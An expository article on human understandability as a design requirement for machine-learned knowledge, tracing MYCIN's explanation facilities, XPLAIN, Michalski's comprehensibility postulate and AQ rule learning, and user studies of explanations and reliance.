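# Human understandability as a design requirement for machine-learned knowledge, from expert systems to large models

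## What it can mean for a learned program to be understandable

Human understandability, as a design requirement in machine learning, means that whatever a program learns from data must take a form people can read. Stricter versions also require that people be able to use it themselves, or learn from it. A design requirement is a condition a system must meet before anyone accepts it. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, many builders of expert systems and early learning programs held their work to some version of this requirement. Most of machine learning then dropped it and judged programs by how accurately they predict. The vocabulary never settled. The usual modern word is "interpretability", and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) points out that most work on it still defines it only informally.

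An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying stored knowledge. Shapiro (1983), in the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, defines it as a program that aims to match or outdo human experts at a skilled decision and that explains its decisions to the user on demand. The stored knowledge usually consists of if-then rules, such as "if the car battery is flat, then conclude, with some degree of confidence, that the fan belt is loose." Programmers at first got these rules by interviewing specialists, which was slow; Shapiro gives one working rule per day as adequate progress. Specialists are often bad at describing how they make decisions, but they can supply examples, as they would for an apprentice. A program that learns from examples takes cases with known answers and constructs a general rule that fits them.

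The form of that rule depends on the method. A decision tree is a chart of questions whose answers lead to a classification. Inductive logic programming uses examples, background facts and definitions to produce logic programs, which are sets of logical rules such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the outputs fit the examples. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) treats such a network and Newton's law of gravitation as the same kind of object, a function with fitted parameters, differing only in size. A large language model is a very big neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, which enables it to answer questions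 in ordinary prose.

### Four demands

People who ask for an understandable program may be asking for any of four things, and they often run them together.

The mildest demand is for an explanation of one decision, such as why a bank rejected a customer's application. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) observe that in this case "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a true reason but explains nothing. They also distinguish accounts of a single decision from accounts of the mechanism behind all of them. The mechanism matters to someone with a more ambitious demand, which is to read everything the program learned, in familiar terms, and see how it would treat new cases.

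A still more ambitious requirement is that a person can apply the learned rule mentally, without a computer, calculator or printed chart. Shapiro called a representation "brain-compatible" if a person can both understand it and check it by mentally applying it to any example. Shapiro judged that some programs of the time were not understandable and that almost none could be checked mentally.

The last demand is that the program teach people. Those who study what it learned should become better at the task and stay better when the program is gone. Donald Michie, the Edinburgh computer scientist whose research grant supported Shapiro's project, made this the highest of his three grades of machine learning. Checking this demand, unlike the others, requires testing people, which turns explanation into "an empirical question", in the words of *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

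### The umbrella tree

Shapiro introduces ID3, a tree-learning program by J. Ross Quinlan, with a toy problem, whether to use an umbrella. Each case has three attributes: the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked. From five lines of examples ID3 builds this tree:

```
weather?
    blustery -> leave it
    dry      -> leave it
    wet      -> sheltered?
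                    yes -> leave it
                    no  -> soaked?
                               yes -> leave it
                               no  -> use it
```

There are three questions and five endpoints. Of the twelve possible combinations of attributes, exactly one leads to the umbrella.

It is easy to explain a single decision made by the tree. If it is raining and someone has no shelter and is already soaked, the tree's answer is to leave the umbrella, and the path through the tree gives those three conditions as the reasons. The explanation is limited because the tree doesn't record why being soaked matters. The reader has to work out that an umbrella can't keep someone dry who is already wet.

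The whole tree is nearly as easy to read. Shapiro translates it into a short paragraph of English, which can be shortened to "use the umbrella if it is wet, you have no shelter and you are not yet soaked." "Wet" and "blustery" are alternative values of the same attribute, so the tree has no place for rain with a strong wind. A reader can notice this gap by looking at the whole tree, but has no reason to notice it when given only a single explanation, such as "it is blustery, so leave the umbrella."

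The tree also passes the mental test. Shapiro concluded from experiments with chess endgames that people can process a decision tree if its tests form a single line of no more than about seven. This tree has a line of three tests and requires no arithmetic.

The learned rule about when to take an umbrella won't help adults who have been out in the rain make better decisions, though it might help a small child. Whether a learned rule teaches someone depends on what they already knew, so we can't tell by inspecting the rule alone.

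### The same tree with thousands of nodes

Suppose a decision tree uses hundreds of attributes and has 4,095 nodes. If every question has two answers and the tree is perfectly balanced, each case passes through eleven questions to reach one of 2,048 endpoints. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes this gap between the size of a tree and the length of a path through it. Because the path is short, a person can check the explanation of a single decision, although going through eleven conditions is tedious. Perfect balance is a generous assumption, though, and without it some paths are longer. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) reports that when trees could grow up to twenty levels deep, the explanations were much longer than the five to nine conditions it cites as a suggested limit of human understanding.

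Nobody can read through 2,048 endpoints and say what the tree does in general, and a missing branch for windy rain would be very hard to spot. In *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1986), Quinlan described real trees that were accurate and efficient but too complex for experts to understand. He doubted that such opaque structures deserve to be called knowledge "no matter how well they function".

People also fail to apply a tree from memory, even when it is much smaller than this one. In the user study in *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people sorted data well when they could see a decision tree's patterns, but much worse from memory. In one scenario, the tree was seven levels deep and had ten positive endpoints.

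Teaching from the tree is probably impractical too, since a learner can hardly study a tree that nobody can take in as a whole. But the tree could still label an endless supply of practice cases, and a person might improve by working through them without reading the tree itself. So meeting one of the four demands does not always require meeting the one before it.

### Meeting one demand without the next

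A reader can follow how a giant decision tree reaches a single decision but cannot understand the tree as a whole. A large language model is a more extreme case because it will produce a reason for any answer on request, yet the person asking cannot read its parameters.

Doctors can read some medical models but can't calculate their results in their heads. A sparse logistic regression, for example, converts a weighted sum of a few measurements into a probability. It fits on one line, but a term such as 0.41 × age requires a calculator. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* that such models remain unusable at the bedside, however interpretable they look.

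Neurologists can calculate a score called 2HELPS2B in their heads to estimate the risk of seizures from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. According to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*, its developers used machine learning to derive it from 5,427 monitored cases. Of its six items, brief bursts of a certain rhythmic discharge count for two points, and the other five, which include a history of seizures, count for one each. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, 2 means 27%, and 4 means 73%. Anyone who can recognise the patterns can add up the points, but that does not guarantee that using the score improves a doctor's own reading of an EEG. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 short recordings and found that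 the seizure rate rose from 12% at a score of 1 to 100% at 4 or more, though very few recordings scored that high. They studied how well the score predicts seizures and did not test whether doctors who had used it for a year read unscored recordings any better. Teaching people a readable rule can even harm their performance. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, reports that people given a learned logical theory did worse at a simple game than people who taught themselves.

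A program can also help people with every case without teaching them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Half the participants had a chatbot with the solutions ready, which was then taken away without warning. In the second, better-controlled experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the chatbot group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The loss was mainly among people who said they had used the chatbot to get answers directly (65%). Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the unassisted group (76%). People chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison does not prove that hints are harmless. In a game experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), assistance improved play while it lasted but gave no reliable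 advantage afterwards. Players who scored higher with help tended to score lower without it. Neither experiment concerned a program explaining its own workings, but both measured how people perform once the help is gone, which is what the teaching demand is about.

Lipton's essay tries to sort out this same confusion in the research literature of the 2010s. It divides interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation, and distinguishes three senses of transparency, none of which includes teaching. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and step through its calculations in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure, for instance when it is proven to always settle on a unique solution. By these standards, no type of model is inherently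 understandable, and a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by these three senses and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

### A requirement and an explanation after the fact

Suppose the tree with 4,095 nodes is in service and its users complain. Its builders could keep the tree and write a second program that produces a short account of each decision. That is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Or they could rule out trees of that size and have the learning program search again among smaller ones. Gambhir and colleagues call this approach intrinsic, because the constraint is on the form of the model. The constraint becomes a design requirement when any model that breaks it is rejected,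 however accurate it is. Shapiro asked for this in 1983, when he wrote that computer induction would have to be "constrained to produce only human-friendly (understandable) rules".

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues write the requirement into the mathematics. Their system looks for a set S of yes-or-no rules that solves

maximise U(S), subject to |S| ≤ m and depth(r) ≤ d for every rule r in S,

where U measures how well the rules predict on patients held back from the search, m is the largest number of rules allowed, and d caps how many logical operations one rule may combine. Each satisfied rule counts one point, and a total at or above a threshold marks the patient as high-risk. A formula with decimal weights might predict better, but it is never a candidate. Language models propose rules, and ordinary code tests them against patient data and throws out those that fail. One result is a four-line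 checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis. Three of its lines concern FEV1, the volume of air a patient can force out in one second, as a percentage of the predicted value: a fall of at least 15% from the best of the past five years, a current value of 50% or less, and a current value of 30% or less. The fourth is a long course of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A reader can work out from the list alone that any patient at or below 30% is automatically high-risk, since that patient meets the 50% rule as well.

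Post-hoc explanation is attractive, Lipton says, because it leaves the opaque model unchanged and so sacrifices no predictive performance. But the explanation can be plausible but wrong. He describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to produce commentary like that of human players. Nothing in this system ensures that the commentary reflects what actually determined the choice. When the explanation is itself a simpler model, researchers can at least measure its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original.

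### Understanding and trust

A reader who notices that the umbrella tree has no branch for windy rain understands it better than before and should trust it less in a storm. People can also trust a model without understanding it. Lipton argues that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. He also considers trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on where the errors fall. If a model goes wrong only where people would too, relying on it is no worse than relying on people, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need a supervisor.

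Experiments suggest that making a model easier to simulate does not necessarily help people use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed 3,800 participants models that behaved identically and differed only in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at simulating its predictions, but no better at following them when doing so would have helped. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in.

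Explanations in prose show a similar pattern. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and Liao (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

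## Expert systems that explained their advice

Medical expert systems of the 1970s could explain their advice by printing the rules they were using, because their knowledge was already stored as rules that a doctor could read. A language model instead composes a separate account of its advice. The builders of the expert systems wanted users to be able to ask, at any point in a session, why the program needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and to get back the actual reasoning steps in familiar terms.

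### From a debugging command to a requirement

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its builders got its rules from specialists by discussing difficult patients with them, because asking them to tell everything they knew was "totally useless", according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*.

MYCIN's builders could not later recall when they first thought of making the program explain itself. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in their 1984 book about the project, traces the feature to a debugging aid. Each question MYCIN asked came from a rule it was evaluating, and Edward Shortliffe, whose dissertation described the program, added a command called RULE that displayed this rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the group saw that the same rule in English would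 partly justify the question to a doctor. They wrote a translator, and the translated rule was the only explanation MYCIN offered when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

That year Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published an essay about a program his group had built to diagnose acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions using decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of possible outcomes, but Gorry did not think this could be the sole basis of a program for clinicians in such a field. He argued that for experts to use and improve a program directly, it must explain its actions in terms a physician understands. It must show the facts and steps behind each deduction so that the expert "can correct one or more of them if necessary". The expert must also be able to check easily what information the program holds on a subject.

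Gorry was thinking of experts who would improve the program. The Stanford group extended his argument to doctors who would only consult it and might not accept it without explanations. RULE did not meet Gorry's standard because it showed one rule without the chain of reasoning around it. Randall Davis, who joined the project at about this time, made the rest of the chain visible while working on his thesis program, TEIRESIAS, which also helped experts add new rules. He turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to follow the reasoning up to the top goal, and added HOW, which followed it down the branches.

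### One consultation, step by step

MYCIN reasons backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks for rules that draw conclusions about identity. The conditions of those rules become goals in turn, and where no rule can settle one, the program puts a question to the doctor. It keeps a record of every goal and every rule it tried, including why a rule failed. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, call this record the history tree and print part of a consultation that runs through it. The relevant branch looks like this:

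```
What is the organism?
    Rule 003 needs its category
        Rule 037 needs four facts:
            Gram stain: negative      (answer to question 11)
            shape: rod                (already known)
            oxygen use: facultative   (from Rule 027)
            caught in hospital?       (question 15, now on screen)
```

When MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN first restates the query in full, in case it has misread it, and then gives its goal of determining the organism's category. It then shows Rule 037, separating the three conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions include the result of the Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, and that the organism is facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection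 in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if every condition definitely holds.

The doctor types WHY again to move up a level, and MYCIN answers that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to determine the organism's identity. The doctor then moves down by asking HOW the program knows that the organism is facultative. Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the doctor asks HOW it knows that the Gram stain is negative, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question. A doctor who mistrusts the advice can trace it this way to a particular rule or laboratory result and dispute that.

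The program uses templates to translate its rules into English. For example, the LISP expression `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` becomes a clause meaning that the organism's Gram stain is negative. Because rules are built from a library of only 60 such components, programmers do not have to write a description for each new rule. Generating explanations from the rules also keeps them consistent with the program, whereas programmers who write explanations by hand can later change the code and forget to update the text.

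After the session the doctor could type questions in English, which MYCIN matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. The doctor could also ask why something had not happened. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the one rule that could have concluded streptococcus and reported that the rule required a round organism, whereas this one was a rod. Other answers were much harder to follow. When asked how it had used the organism's oxygen needs, MYCIN listed 17 rules by number: three that had used the fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine that had failed for other reasons. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, argues that negative questions need some test of relevance, because there are indefinitely many reasons why something was not concluded and most would seem irrelevant.

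### Why the builders wanted it, and whether doctors did

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for an expert system to explain its reasoning. Builders and users need to understand what the system contains to maintain it and use it well. Builders also need to debug it, because they add rules a few at a time. Explanations can also teach users, who are likely to come back if they learn something. Acceptance depends on convincing potential users and managers, from a few test cases, that the system reaches its conclusions sensibly. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, so they must understand it and sometimes need persuading that it is right.

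Persuasion can work against the other aims. An explanation that persuades equally well when the advice is wrong makes errors harder to catch, a danger that later experiments with language models highlighted. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, notes that some explanations satisfy users without giving them what they would need to refute the conclusion. He proposes judging an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it.

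The evidence that doctors wanted explanations comes from a survey by Teach and Shortliffe, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. The survey covered 146 physicians, though the 1984 book elsewhere gives the number as 200. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing in August 1980. The other 61 were the 41% who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors picked at random within each specialty. The doctors rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and gave the highest rating to explaining its advice.

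| The program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

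The table does not show that the doctors preferred explanation to accuracy, because they were never asked to choose between them. The accuracy statements required a program that never errs, and no statement required one that is right as often as a good specialist. Teach and Shortliffe went further than their data when they concluded that systems without these abilities were unlikely to be clinically effective, however accurate their advice. They doubted that a national survey would produce very different results, but conceded in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty from a sample drawn almost entirely from academic doctors and their affiliates.

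What people ask for in a questionnaire may also differ from what they use. Gilbert reports that people explain things to each other throughout their conversations, but that people working with computers seldom asked for explanations, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. They may not have expected a useful reply, or may have found the situation too strange for ordinary conversation. MYCIN never entered routine use, so nobody could observe whether doctors who could use WHY and HOW caught more of its mistakes in practice than doctors given only its advice.

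### A rule without its reason

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, discovered their main weakness when he tried to teach with them. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, on the assumption that rules taken from experts would be understandable and useful to learners. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he describes his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student.

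One MYCIN rule prohibits prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. A student can call up the rule and see which goal it serves, but not why it is true, because the program does not contain the reason. Tetracycline builds up in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can deliberately break the rule when the infection might kill the child. Someone who has only the rule cannot tell how serious the drug's harm would be. Davis had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to justify its rules, so Clancey's contribution was to work out what was missing and how much depended on it.

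When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey's explanation is that the steps between premise and conclusion are the same from case to case, so an experienced doctor does not need to go through them.

MYCIN's rules could also mislead readers about how an expert would approach a case, even if they understood every word. One meningitis rule applied if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to keep MYCIN from asking the doctor about a child's drinking, but the rule read as though age affected the diagnosis. The order of MYCIN's questions could mislead them too. It asked about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543, and the rules were numbered in the order people had typed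 them in.

Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already know. A full account of how tetracycline stains teeth soon gets into chemical bonding, which is more detail than most doctors want, so the explanation can stop at stained teeth, an obviously bad outcome. A demonstration program restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis as steps in a familiar story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Alcoholism, for instance, lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

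Clancey doubted that writing these causal steps into the rules themselves would produce a program that diagnosed well. Doctors usually cannot observe how an organism got into the body and instead infer it after making the diagnosis, so a program that had to establish each step first would often get stuck. The knowledge that makes a rule intelligible is therefore partly separate from the knowledge needed to apply it, and a system that explains itself well needs both.

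### Putting the reasons back

Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN's rules that made the diagnostic strategy explicit. It had a hierarchy of diseases and a set of meta-rules, or rules about how to use the other rules. One meta-rule is to pursue unusual causes of a suspected disease, and it comes after a rule for common causes. In Southwick's example, a user who asks why it matters whether a patient has recently been in hospital learns that the program is looking into her medical history to get a more complete picture. This explains the order of the questions, but not what a hospital stay has to do with infection. Converting the rules took many hours with the doctors who had written them, because the purpose of each condition had to be worked out again.

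William Swartout dealt with the missing medical reasons while working on an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked him questions aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not have given that explanation. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer needed the medical reasons to write the code but did not have to include them for the program to run.

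His solution was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advice program and records its reason for each part. It starts from a model of medical causes and a set of general principles. One principle is to reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that causes the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. XPLAIN searches the causal model for such findings and writes a check for each one into the advice program. For digitalis, these findings include low potassium and high calcium. Like too much digitalis, both make parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm, which can lead to a life-threatening disturbance.

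When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the program replies with this causal argument and the resulting change in dose. If the doctor then asks the same about calcium, the program gives a shorter reply that points out the similarity to potassium. The old program answered the calcium question only by saying that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as a step in beginning therapy. Its longer explanations mixed medicine with bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list of reasons for reducing the dose.

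The old program had also listed advanced age and thyroid function among the sensitivities to digitalis. Swartout came to think they did not belong there, because they tend to slow the drug's removal from the body and do not make the heart more sensitive to it. A trace of the old code would not have helped anyone notice this, because the code listed all the factors in the same way. When a program states the causal reason for each factor, a medical reader can disagree with that reason.

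Swartout rebuilt only major portions of the digitalis program, and his evidence of improvement was a comparison of the printed explanations, which doesn't show whether doctors would prescribe better with them. His method also requires someone to write down the causal model and the principles before the program exists, and few builders took on that work. Southwick found in 1991 that many commercial shells, ready-made frameworks to which companies added their own rules, still offered only minor variations on WHY and HOW, partly because they had nowhere to store the extra knowledge that a fuller explanation needs.

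## Learning rules in the expert's own terms

Someone had to write down a causal model for XPLAIN and hundreds of rules for MYCIN. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, called the difficulty of getting such knowledge from specialists the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* mentions a loan officer who happily discussed particular clients and how their loans had turned out, "but was reluctant to generalize".

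Learning programs offered a way round the bottleneck. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie calls this approach automated extraction of knowledge from example decisions. Readability seemed an obvious condition at the time because the learned rules were going into an expert system, where specialists would check them and users would see them as explanations.

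Meta-DENDRAL, built at Stanford in the 1970s, was an early learner of this kind. It worked with data from mass spectrometers, which break molecules into charged fragments and weigh them so that chemists can infer the molecules' structure. An earlier program, DENDRAL, inferred structures using chemists' knowledge of how molecules break. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes DENDRAL as the first expert system and Meta-DENDRAL as an extension that used examples to learn rules for interpreting mass spectra. The rules stated which bonds tend to break in which arrangements of atoms, so chemists could judge them using their own knowledge of chemistry. In 1976 the Stanford group published some of the rules, for a family of steroids, in a chemistry journal.

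### Michalski's postulate

Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, turned this practice into a principle. His comprehensibility postulate of 1983 requires computer induction to produce symbolic descriptions that resemble, in structure and meaning, what a human expert might write after studying the same cases. Each part of a description should be understandable as a single piece of information and translate directly into ordinary language.

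*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports that Michalski considered the postulate "crucial". He still held to it in 1997, when he and Kaufman, in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, made it the main constraint on their system that an expert in the field should find its descriptions easy to understand and interpret.

The postulate does not specify how close the resemblance must be or who should judge it. Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that researchers rarely did more than equate comprehensibility with simplicity, so a learner met the requirement if it produced short logical rules. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on the plausibility of learned rules in four subject areas. People showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two areas they somewhat preferred longer ones. But people may find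 a rule convincing without being able to apply it correctly, so short rules may still be easier to use.

Michalski's group also put accuracy ahead of readability when it evaluated its programs. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues argue that the most important criterion is how accurately the rules classify new cases. They also write that the rules are easy to interpret and comprehend, but they measured only the rules' accuracy and size. The postulate limited the kind of output the program could produce, and the group judged that output mainly by its accuracy.

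### How AQ learns a rule

AQ is the method behind AQ15 and its predecessors, and Michalski first described it in 1969. It searches for rules that cover all the positive examples of a class and none of the negative ones. Michalski and Kaufman illustrate its output with cartoon robots, some of which belong to "Class 1". Six robots are enough to follow the steps:

| Robot | Head | Jacket | Smiling | Class 1 |
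|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | round | red | yes | yes |
| 2 | round | blue | no | yes |
| 3 | square | yellow | yes | yes |
| 4 | round | yellow | no | no |
| 5 | square | red | yes | no |
| 6 | square | blue | yes | no |

AQ starts from one positive case, the seed. Suppose it is robot 1. The program looks for the most general conditions that still fit the seed and exclude every negative case. Robot 5 differs from the seed only in having a square head, so the rule must require a round head, and this excludes robot 6 too. Robot 4 differs from the seed in two ways, the yellow jacket and the missing smile. Either difference will exclude it, which gives two candidate rules:

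```
round head AND jacket red or blue
round head AND smiling
```

AQ keeps the candidate that does best on a criterion the user chooses. If the criterion is to cover as many positive cases as possible, AQ keeps the first candidate, because it also covers robot 2.

The program then sets robots 1 and 2 aside and takes robot 3, the only remaining positive case, as its new seed. Robots 5 and 6 differ from it only in jacket colour, so the rule must require a yellow jacket. Robot 4 also has a yellow jacket, but it has a round head and isn't smiling. The candidates are therefore "yellow jacket and square head" and "yellow jacket and smiling". Each covers one positive case and has two conditions, so the six examples don't favour either. If the user's criterion ranks head shape above facial expression, AQ ends with two rules: a robot is in Class 1 if it has a round head and a red or blue jacket, or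 if it has a square head and a yellow jacket. These rules don't show that there was a tie, so a reader could easily conclude that the program had found smiling irrelevant.

Real cases seldom separate so neatly. Michalski and colleagues tried AQ15 on records of 286 breast cancer patients, predicting whether the disease would return within five years. The program needed 41 alternative rules with 160 conditions in total, which is a lot for a doctor to read. When they kept only the most representative rule for each outcome, seven conditions were left and accuracy on patients held back for testing rose slightly, from 66% to 68%. Five specialists had averaged 64%. But on a harder problem, locating a patient's original tumour among 22 possible sites, cutting the rules this way lowered accuracy from 39% to 29%.

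Once the rules are shortened, many patients no longer match any of them exactly, so AQ15 calculates how nearly each patient fits each rule and picks the best fit. Michalski and colleagues present this as a deliberate division, with part of a concept's meaning in the rules and part in the method of matching. A doctor who has read all seven conditions has therefore seen only part of what decides the prediction.

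Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, also designed their program to learn simple, comprehensible rules from data in which the examples contain errors or the attributes describe them poorly.

### The soybean comparison

In 1980 Michalski and Chilausky published a direct comparison of two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one stated by experts and one learned by a program from the experts' decisions. It covered 15 diseases, with 290 cases for learning and 340 for testing. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the description accompanying the public version of the data, lists 35 attributes, such as the month, the rainfall and the appearance of the leaves.

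For one set of rules, the researchers wrote down how plant pathologists said they made their diagnoses. For the other, they gave an AQ program the diagnosed cases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, report these results on 340 test cases:

| | Rules stated by experts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
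| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The first row shows that the plant pathologists' stated rules often failed to reproduce their own diagnoses of soybean diseases, while rules learned from those diagnoses nearly always succeeded, which is good evidence for the bottleneck. It does not show that the program was better than the pathologists at recognising the diseases, because their diagnoses were used as the correct answers. The difference between the two sets of rules shrinks to about three points if a diagnosis counts as correct whenever it appears among the alternatives, but a grower choosing between nearly three diagnoses on average would still want the first one to be right.

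None of these figures measures how readable experts found the learned rules. Michalski and colleagues expected if-then rules to be easy to understand and correct. But they conceded that rules in the form their program learned, a list of alternatives each made up of several conditions, can be very long and have no direct relationship to human descriptions.

Purple seed stain illustrates the problem. To explain their notation, Michalski and colleagues describe the disease by three conditions: it is September or October, the seeds are abnormal, and they are purple. The learned rule has two alternatives. The first has eight conditions, including normal plant height and minor severity. The second has only three conditions, none of them about seed colour: the leaves are normal, the seeds are abnormal, and the seeds are of normal size.

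A rule like this can be accurate because it only has to separate purple seed stain from the other diseases in the data. Michalski and Kaufman distinguish such discriminating descriptions from characteristic ones, which give the properties that members of a class share. A pathologist asked to describe purple seed stain would presumably mention the purple seeds. The second alternative uses the pathologist's vocabulary and is easy to follow, but it does not seem to meet the postulate's requirement that it resemble the pathologist's description in meaning.

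The experts' rules also had two structural features that the learned rules lacked. They separated the important signs of a disease, which together carried 80% of the weight, from signs that merely confirmed it. They could also include conditions that applied only at certain times, such as the requirement that downy mildew should produce mouldy seeds if the month is September or October.

Readable rules did help someone find a problem later. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, re-examined the study in 1990 and 1991 and noticed that the two rules for Phyllosticta leaf spot contradicted each other. The experts' rule required normal or heavier rainfall, and the learned rule required normal or lighter. Edwards then compared two files of soybean cases and found the same disagreement, with dry conditions in one and wet in the other. It was impossible to tell which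 was correct. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on the resulting notes to the keepers of the public data. The contradiction would have been much harder to notice if the program had learned a long list of numerical weights.

Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the experts' rules by hand, even for a simple rule. The original figures may still be right, because the public data file was apparently not identical to the one Michalski and Chilausky had used. The public file recorded 144 plants as having stems that were normal but had fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no".

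### Seven rules made from fifty-nine

In the soybean study, the learned rules went straight into the diagnostic program. Michie also describes a drug-design project whose learned rules were meant for people to work on. Researchers in Oxford and at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London studied compounds related to the antibiotic trimethoprim, which blocks an enzyme in *E. coli*. They wanted rules that would predict which compounds block the enzyme best and would make sense to chemists deciding what to synthesise next.

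Researchers applied inductive logic programming to test results for 55 drugs to learn when one drug is better than another. According to one learned rule, drug A is better than drug B if A has a small, polar group of atoms at position 3 with two further electrical properties, A also has a group at position 4, and B has nothing attached at position 5.

The program found 59 rules. The researchers then made seven "consensus rules" by hand from the features that appeared most often. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the data for testing, the consensus rules were right about 85% of the time. Without human help, learning programs were right about 67% of the time, whether they used logic, a neural network or statistical regression.

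The unedited logical rules were thus no more accurate than the alternatives, and all the gain came from editing. Their advantage was that a person could edit them, whereas nobody can look through a neural network's parameters and pick out recurring chemical features. Michie adds that the explicit rules deepened the researchers' insight into how the shape of the molecules mattered.

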